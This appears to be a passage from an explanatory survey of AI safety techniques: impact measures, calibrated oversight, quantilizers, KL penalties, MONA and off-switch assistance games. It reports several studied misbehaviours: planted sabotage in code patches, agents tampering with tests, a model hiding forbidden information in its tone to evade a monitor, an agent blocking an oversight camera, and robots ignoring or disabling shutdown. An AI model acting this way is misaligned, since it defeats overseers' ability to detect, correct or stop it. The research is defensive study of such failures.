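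The scheme is ingenious, but it works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on. A more practical suggestion was to exempt one channel, such as a message to the operators, from the penalty. The AI can then give useful advice, but the penalty no longer guards against harm from the message itself, which was the original problem with oracles.

### Why the research slowed

Krakovna and colleagues, who tested their method in gridworlds, described it as only some of the ingredients for a solution and said there could be bad incentives they had not considered. Turner went on to study the broader question of why agents seek power, and his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes AUP as part of that subject.

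The published objections are mostly practical. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. He adds that there has been little research on agents that can observe only part of that state. An agent that works on the internet cannot list the possible states, and may have no way to learn how well it could pursue thirty arbitrary goals.

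Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep part of the idea in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a theoretical paper that again uses the world without the agent as a baseline. They point out that a robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a lower reference point, the value of a world unrelated to what people want. If the baseline is worth 100 and the unrelated world is worth 0, an agent that leaves a value of 98 has done slight damage, while one that leaves 10 has undone most of what people had built. Unlike an impact measure, this definition depends on what people value, so it helps with analysing catastrophes but does not give an agent a penalty it could calculate without knowing human preferences.

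### Calibrated conservatism

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents. They identify three problems with the original: it requires estimates of the value of each auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and provides no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that scores actions, such as a smaller language model that reviews code.

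The agent proposes several actions, including a conservative fallback a₀, and gives each a usefulness score U. CCO then calculates

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i(s, a) is the score from overseer i. It carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ and checks whether any harm resulted. It then adjusts the weight:

λ_new = λ + η × (ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operators will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in twenty.

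Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions, the average harm is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_max is a weight high enough to force the fallback every time. If λ₀ is 0, λ_max is 3 and η is 0.3, a 5% target guarantees at most 8.7% after 300 decisions and 5.4% after 3,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The proof assumes that the fallback is always harmless, that every other action receives some penalty, and that somebody observes the harm after each action. It does not require good overseers. If they cannot tell harmful actions from safe ones, λ rises until the agent uses the fallback more often. The quality of the overseers therefore affects how much useful work the agent still does, but the limit on harm comes from counting past failures.

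The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with up to 4, 8 or 12 rounds of work. The shortest served as the fallback. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the longest. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each reviewed the patches with only four random files from the project for context.

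| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the longest patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO kept close to its targets, but the reviewers contributed little. Suppose an operator used the longest patch on one randomly chosen problem in eleven and the shortest on the rest. The expected rate of planted flaws would also be 5.0%, and the operator would solve about 13.5% of the problems. CCO solved 14.3%, which is only two or three more problems out of 300. CCO's advantage is that it does not need to know the rate of sabotage in advance. When the researchers raised that rate from 20% to 80% partway through a test with a 5% target, CCO let through 6.1% during the worst phase, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote that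 also adjusted itself.

The results were better in a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical choices. Without oversight, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. With a 15% target, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5. In another game, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward.

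Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent could harm rose and fell with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, about 23%, CCO earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. The fixed weight made the agent wait too long in winter, when there were fewer animals to harm.

CCO can set the weight if people can recognise harm after it happens. The researchers had planted the security flaws, so they always knew when one got through, but a company whose agent hid a flaw might not find it for years. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens only slightly if reports of harm arrive late or contain random errors, but a systematic failure to notice harm can add a permanent error. They also say that CCO is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It learns by allowing some failures, which is acceptable for a bad patch but not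 for an irreversible disaster.

The method also now requires somebody to define harm, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary. Because Δ uses absolute differences, a patch that every reviewer prefers to the fallback receives the same penalty as one they all consider worse by the same amount.

### Checking for irreversible actions

A simpler way to protect the vase is to label the actions that could break it. Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a program that sends email, and developers can state in advance what each tool does. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses four labels, each with a rule.

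| Label | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Working out the date of "next Friday" | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Listing emails | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Moving a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Sending an email or paying for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

One approach labels tools by the consequences of using them. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient will have read it. A checking program can then replay an agent's actions and find every broken rule without estimating value or simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing.

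Training a small model to follow the rules worked well on familiar tools but did not transfer reliably to new ones. In 498 office tasks with familiar tools, the original model took 94 destructive actions without asking, and the trained one took none. In 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools, the original model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names in training reduced the number only to 19. The models seem to have learnt to ask before using particular tools, without learning the general rule.

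It is therefore safer to enforce the rule outside the model, with software that blocks any destructive call the user has not confirmed. Kovalenko and Redchych describe other systems that restrict each call to the permissions it needs or block actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the marks are only advisory. One survey of 98,291 tools found that the marks were widely used but too coarse to show what a call would do.

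Labels also don't capture the combined effects of many permitted actions. Osogami argues that people can usually spot a single harmful action but cannot be confident about a sequence of thousands. He proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without human involvement, and raising the limit only after experience with slightly shorter sequences has shown very low risk. The main advantage over an impact measure is that a regulator could enforce this limit without observing the state of the world. The weakness is that a good record over 1,000 steps does not prove that the next step will be safe, especially if, as Osogami warns, an agent might behave well until it has a chance to do otherwise.

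## Limited optimisation: quantilizers and myopic training

Impact measures limit what an AI does to the world. Quantilizers and myopic training limit the optimisation itself.

Searching hard is risky because the score an AI maximises never exactly matches what people want. Suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market, and one trading plan in 100,000 makes an enormous profit by causing a crash, which doesn't affect the score. An AI that compares ten plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. An AI that compares a million plans using the same score will almost certainly find one and choose it because it scores highest.

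This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems about agents, warns that the worst forms tend to appear only under strong optimisation, so tests on a weaker system may miss them. Milder forms are already common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), reports that AI agents often write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their programs, or tamper with the tests.

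### How a quantilizer works

In 2015, the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that an AI should pick a good action at random instead of looking for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by their expected score.
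2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until they make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution's probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

If γ(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer takes that action with a probability Q(a) of at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be a hidden cost that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. The expected cost is then

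Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The last sum is the expected cost of drawing an action from the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that amount. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are or which actions cause them.

In the stock market example, suppose the trusted distribution describes a human trader whose plan has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a crash that costs $1 billion.

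| Who chooses the plan | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| The trader | 0.001% | $10,000 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.1 | At most 0.01% | At most $100,000 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.01 | At most 0.1% | At most $1 million |
| A maximiser | 100% | $1 billion |

The quantilizers reach these limits only if every plan that causes a crash scores high enough to be kept. In return for the added risk, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a plan that on average scores higher than 99.5% of the trader's plans.

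Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. If any action could have hidden harms, the only way to guarantee the limit is to make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. A quantilizer raises the highest-scoring actions to this maximum.

Her proposal refined satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any action that scores above some minimum. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since the maximiser would easily reach the minimum. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if a person rarely would.

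### Why few researchers pursued quantilizers

The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions would come from. Treating every outcome as equally likely won't work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that quantilizers built this way still tend to seek power under most goals. For instance, if an agent can reach ten outcomes by avoiding shutdown and only one by accepting it, most ways of scoring the outcomes will rank one of the ten highest.

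Human behaviour is a more natural choice, but it limits what the quantilizer can achieve. If a person would find a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000.

The same arithmetic makes the bound weak against rare disasters. People might accept a hundredfold increase in the risk of a bad trade, but not in the risk of a catastrophe. Checking that the original risk was one in a million would also take millions of observations.

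Repeated choices are a bigger problem. Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and a person has a 1% chance of taking each one. The person would cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately can make each one up to 100 times as likely, so it could take all five with certainty. Designers could restore the hundredfold limit by applying the quantilizer once to the whole plan. But the AI could then do no better than the best 1% of complete plans a person might follow, which leaves little room for improvement on a long task.

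The post *When to use quantilization* examines the assumptions behind the bound. One is that the trusted behaviour has little hidden cost. This is plausible when people write the score for a task they do themselves, since they may forget to penalise unfamiliar failures but should remember the mistakes they often make. The bound also assumes that effects left out of the score are never beneficial. If the hidden benefits of a trader's ordinary plans balanced the hidden harm of a few others, the average hidden cost would be zero, but a quantilizer could still pick mostly harmful plans, and the bound would be wrong.

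These objections make quantilizers hard to use, but they do not refute the bound where its assumptions hold. A few researchers kept working on the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilization to agents that receive faulty rewards, but left open how an agent could adjust its cut-off as it learns. LessWrong lists several later projects under the same topic, including designs for agents that aim for a set level of success instead of the maximum.

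### Is a KL penalty a quantilizer?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's judgments to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. To keep the chatbot's answers close to those of a reference model, developers subtract a KL penalty. The chatbot maximises

E[r] − β × Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

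where r is the reward, π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the chatbot and the reference model give to answer x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the KL divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

The commenter in the LessWrong thread who called this an accidental quantilizer had a point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty has the form

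π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, the chatbot starts from a trusted distribution and makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reference model would never give an answer, neither would the chatbot. The resemblance isn't entirely accidental either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the penalty's main purpose in RLHF as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model.

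But a KL penalty does not limit how much more likely a single answer can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. The table compares this quantilizer with a policy that can diverge from the same distribution in any way, up to 4.6 nats.

| | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on an answer's probability | Multiplied by 100 if it is in the top 1%, otherwise reduced to zero | Grows exponentially with the reward |
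| Highest possible probability for a one-in-a-million answer | 0.01% | About 38% |

A single answer that exploits a large error in the reward can therefore use up almost the whole KL allowance, so the quantilizer's bound does not carry over.

### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

To show how badly this can go, Kwa and colleagues model the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and examine how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

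"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than that model. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer whose reward contains an enormous error. For example, giving errors larger than t a total probability of 10/t raises the average reward by at least about 10. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare those errors were in the reference model.

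| Size of error, t | New probability of a larger error | KL cost if the old probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if the old probability was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for exploiting an error falls towards zero as the error grows, while with the light tail it stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually weakening the penalty makes the policy more and more useful if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit.

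They tested two open reward models, built on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for random text and for answers from a Llama chatbot looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get unusually high rewards from the larger model. A policy that used the best example they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

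Light tails don't guarantee success. In experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), true performance eventually fell as a model moved away from its reference. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in these experiments were related to true value, so answers with large errors also tended to be bad.

A quantilizer's bound on harm holds under heavy tails as long as the average hidden harm under the trusted distribution is finite. But Kwa and colleagues analyse an AI that picks at random among answers above a reward threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed enough and unrelated to true value, raising the threshold eventually makes the answers no better than the reference model's. A very selective quantilizer may therefore be safe but not useful.

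### When the reference is only an imitation

The reference model for a chatbot is usually a language model that learnt to predict human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such an imitator does not keep an AI close to what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out that a person would take a certain action, so it gives that action a small probability. Reinforcement learning can then make the action much more likely.

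They prove this for an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any program that predicts people well. A slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts behaviour that maximises reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the predictor must give the second program some weight. If that weight is one in a million, an AI can switch to maximising reward after the event and add at most about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the predictor in total, however long it then acts.

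More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous driving datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, while an AI trained from the same model played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher had a KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learnt to send empty messages, because the student then often sent empty replies too, and the program that scored sentiment gave these a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowance on the first few empty messages. After that, the imitator predicted more of them, so continuing to send them used very little of the allowance.

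GPT-3.5 compared these conversations with the original model's and preferred the original model's 85% of the time when the KL allowance was 10 nats and 89% of the time when it was 20. The experiment shows that an AI can use a small KL allowance to move an imitator into strange but simple behaviour, though the behaviour here was silly rather than dangerous. It did not test the claim that the best ways to maximise reward are simple.

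A quantilizer applied to whole conversations would do better here. With q = 0.01, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million pattern of behaviour to at most one in 10,000. Applying it to each word instead would remove this protection, for the same reason as in the five-step disaster.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody has found a practical way to build the imitator, and it would still need people available to respond to its requests for help.

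### Myopia and MONA

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit many steps in advance. Myopic training gives each action credit only for its immediate reward. This removes the agent's incentive to work towards later rewards, whether through exploits or useful plans.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, address this by adding an overseer's judgment. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise

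r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, a is the action, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The approach is close to the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014.

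Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the reward for the code easy to earn. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

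In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the researchers' made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learnt to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as was possible without knowing nationality, and the change did not affect it.

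The third was a small gridworld in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent did not block the camera and earned only 1 point. MONA still worked with fairly inaccurate approval, but the agent failed when the approval was very inaccurate.

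These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets. But the environments were simple, and the researchers designed them to make multi-step exploits possible. The two that used language models had only two steps each.

### What MONA costs

MONA cannot prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming environment, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which is one of the tricks MIRI reports in current agents. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

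An agent trained with MONA also misses good ideas that its overseer cannot recognise. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learnt that move. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still catch most exploits by monitoring. They developed it for systems whose plans people cannot follow.

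MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The trained model soon learnt to influence the copy through tone, and the exploit returned. In the extreme case, basing approval on actual outcomes would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

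Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied MONA with approval supplied by a trained program, called a learned overseer. In the original data for the gridworld, a neural network trained in the ordinary way exploited the camera 91.5% of the time. One trained with MONA and perfect approval never did so and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

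Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so an agent that hardly learnt the task may not have had time to learn the exploit either. The overseer had also learnt from examples of both intended and exploitative behaviour, which makes the test easier than the case MONA was meant for, where nobody can recognise the exploit.

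### Does accidental use keep the protection?

Developers absorbed the general idea of a quantilizer but not its guarantee. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models were trained with a KL penalty that kept them close to a predictive model. Companies publish little about how they train newer models, so it is hard to say how many still use this penalty or how strong it is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still includes limits on drift among the main defences, but warns that weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward.

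Some common training choices would weaken the protection further. A fixed penalty per word allows more total drift in a longer answer, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total. Developers may also train a model in stages, using the result of each stage as the reference for the next. Five stages of quantilizing with q = 0.01 could make an action up to ten billion times as likely as at the start. With KL penalties, small divergences at each stage do not guarantee a small divergence overall.

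Myopia has a similar weakness. A chatbot scored on each reply separately gets no reward for steering the rest of the conversation, even if its developers chose this method only because it made training easier. That protection disappears when developers train an agent on a long task and reward it for the final result. Farquhar and colleagues found in the gridworld that longer planning horizons tended to improve performance but also made the exploit more likely, so developers who want more capable agents have a reason to lengthen the horizon.

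To keep these protections, developers would have to measure drift from one fixed reference over whole tasks, and base rewards on steps that an overseer can judge. Both changes would probably reduce performance. A company that adopted a KL penalty to keep its chatbot's text readable, or short episodes to simplify training, would have little reason to accept worse performance.

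## Assistance games: learning a goal that only the person knows

Impact measures and quantilizers are meant to limit the damage an AI system does if its goal is wrong. In an assistance game, the system starts out uncertain about the goal and has to learn it from the person it is helping.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the best-known version of the assistance game, usually called CIRL. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches somebody act and works out what reward they seem to be pursuing. A robot that adopted this reward as its own might try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which makes for poor teaching, because someone making coffee efficiently has no reason to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

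CIRL is a game for two players, a person and a robot:

- A parameter, θ, describes what the person wants. Only the person knows it, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value.
- At each step, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the robot. Each sees what the other did.
- Both players have the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot cannot observe it directly.
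- The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Because the person and the robot share the same reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

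Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 in their own work to gain 3.2 from the robot's.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

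Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the same idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off (see the next section). In this game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, and being off is worth 0.

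Suppose a robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It calculates a 75% chance that this is worth 40 to the owner and a 25% chance that it is worth −60. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15. If the robot waits, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 40 = 30. The general formula for the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

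Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, here 30. The second is the expected harm from acting at once, here 15, so Δ is 15. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. This works because the robot learns something about U when the person presses the switch, which it would not if a lightning strike cut the power.

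People make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table instead uses a fixed error rate to compare the three options as the robot becomes more certain.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
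| 75% | 15 | 30 | 25.5 |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 35.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 36 |

A robot that is 75% confident should wait even for a fairly careless owner, but at 99% it should ignore anyone who errs more than about 1.5% of the time. Ignoring the person is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot in an assistance game is supposed to learn, so its reason to defer will tend to weaken as it gathers evidence.

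Later work confirmed that the result depends on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied people with limited reasoning ability and found that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

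Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer even while the robot is still uncertain about θ. In the paper's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

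The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are higher than the value it puts on being off, so it ignores an order to shut down, whatever it learns about θ. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can raise that average by at most 1.9, so no strategy makes the robot worth using.

Carey then considered a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The person can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown. This plan is worth 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, even a sound robot shuts down without doing any work. If the reward equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, even a tiny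 gain from avoiding the button leads to the disaster again.

The off-switch theorems still hold under their assumptions, which include a correct reward formula and correct starting probabilities. But people need an off switch most when something in the system is wrong. Carey therefore called for a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work despite large errors elsewhere. He thought such a system could probably be described within CIRL, but he did not design one. His argument supports the LessWrong commenter's worry about designers' mistakes in CIRL.

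*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function, a single scale on which they could rank every outcome. If some values cannot be compared, the person has no such function. The game allows for uncertainty about which function the person has, but not for the possibility that they have none. The objection matters little for a robot that tidies papers, but it could matter a lot for a system that must weigh liberty against equality.

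### Cost, and the rise of human ratings

Solving these games also seemed to require too much computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information. This is much easier to solve than a general game in which both players have private information, but it is still hard because the planner has to consider every way the person's action could depend on their goal. With ten actions and 20 goals, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Most experiments still used small gridworlds with about ten possible goals or fewer.

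Meanwhile, researchers developed RLHF, a simpler method that uses people's ratings to learn what they want. In an early form, people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this form alongside CIRL. RLHF needs no model of how people behave and no planning over possible goals, which helps explain why it became standard.

RLHF also lacks some of the advantages of assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled, so training may reward deception. Because raters usually judge one reply at a time, a chatbot also has little reason to ask what the user meant. And if the chatbot learns to maximise a fixed reward model, it lacks the uncertainty about its goal that would give it a reason to defer.

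### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, including Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, two of CIRL's inventors, set out to show that much larger assistance games were solvable. They used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from a blueprint and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, including air. There are over 20,000 possible actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

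The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint makes many mistakes at first, so the assistant trained with PPO learnt to build almost nothing. Extra tuning raised its share of the house to only 7%. The tuned version rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which the researchers warned could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

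Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learnt chess and Go by playing itself. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house, and the person's likely next action. The assistant then plans as follows:

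1. It picks a promising action and samples a likely response from the person.
2. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. For example, placing a block with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a block with a 40% chance is worth −0.2.
3. It repeats this for many possible sequences and favours the actions that lead to the best results.

In training, the network learns from the results of this search, and from the actual blueprints and the simulated person's actions.

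With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so most of the computation happens during training.

The simulated person had to behave like a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of human behavior with them. The table gives results for three of these models building alone.

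| Builder | House finished after 3 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model that only maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 82% | 100% |
| Model that imitates the recorded people | 9% | 71% |
| Model that combines imitation with planning | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 95% |

Assistants trained with purely reward-maximising models did worst when paired with the other models, so the researchers used the model that combined imitation with planning for their main comparison. One rival assistant learnt to predict human building from 10,000 simulated games, much as code-completion tools learn from existing programs. Another had the same training and then learnt to imitate an expert human helper, as in the first stage of RLHF.

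| Assistant | House finished | Simulated person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

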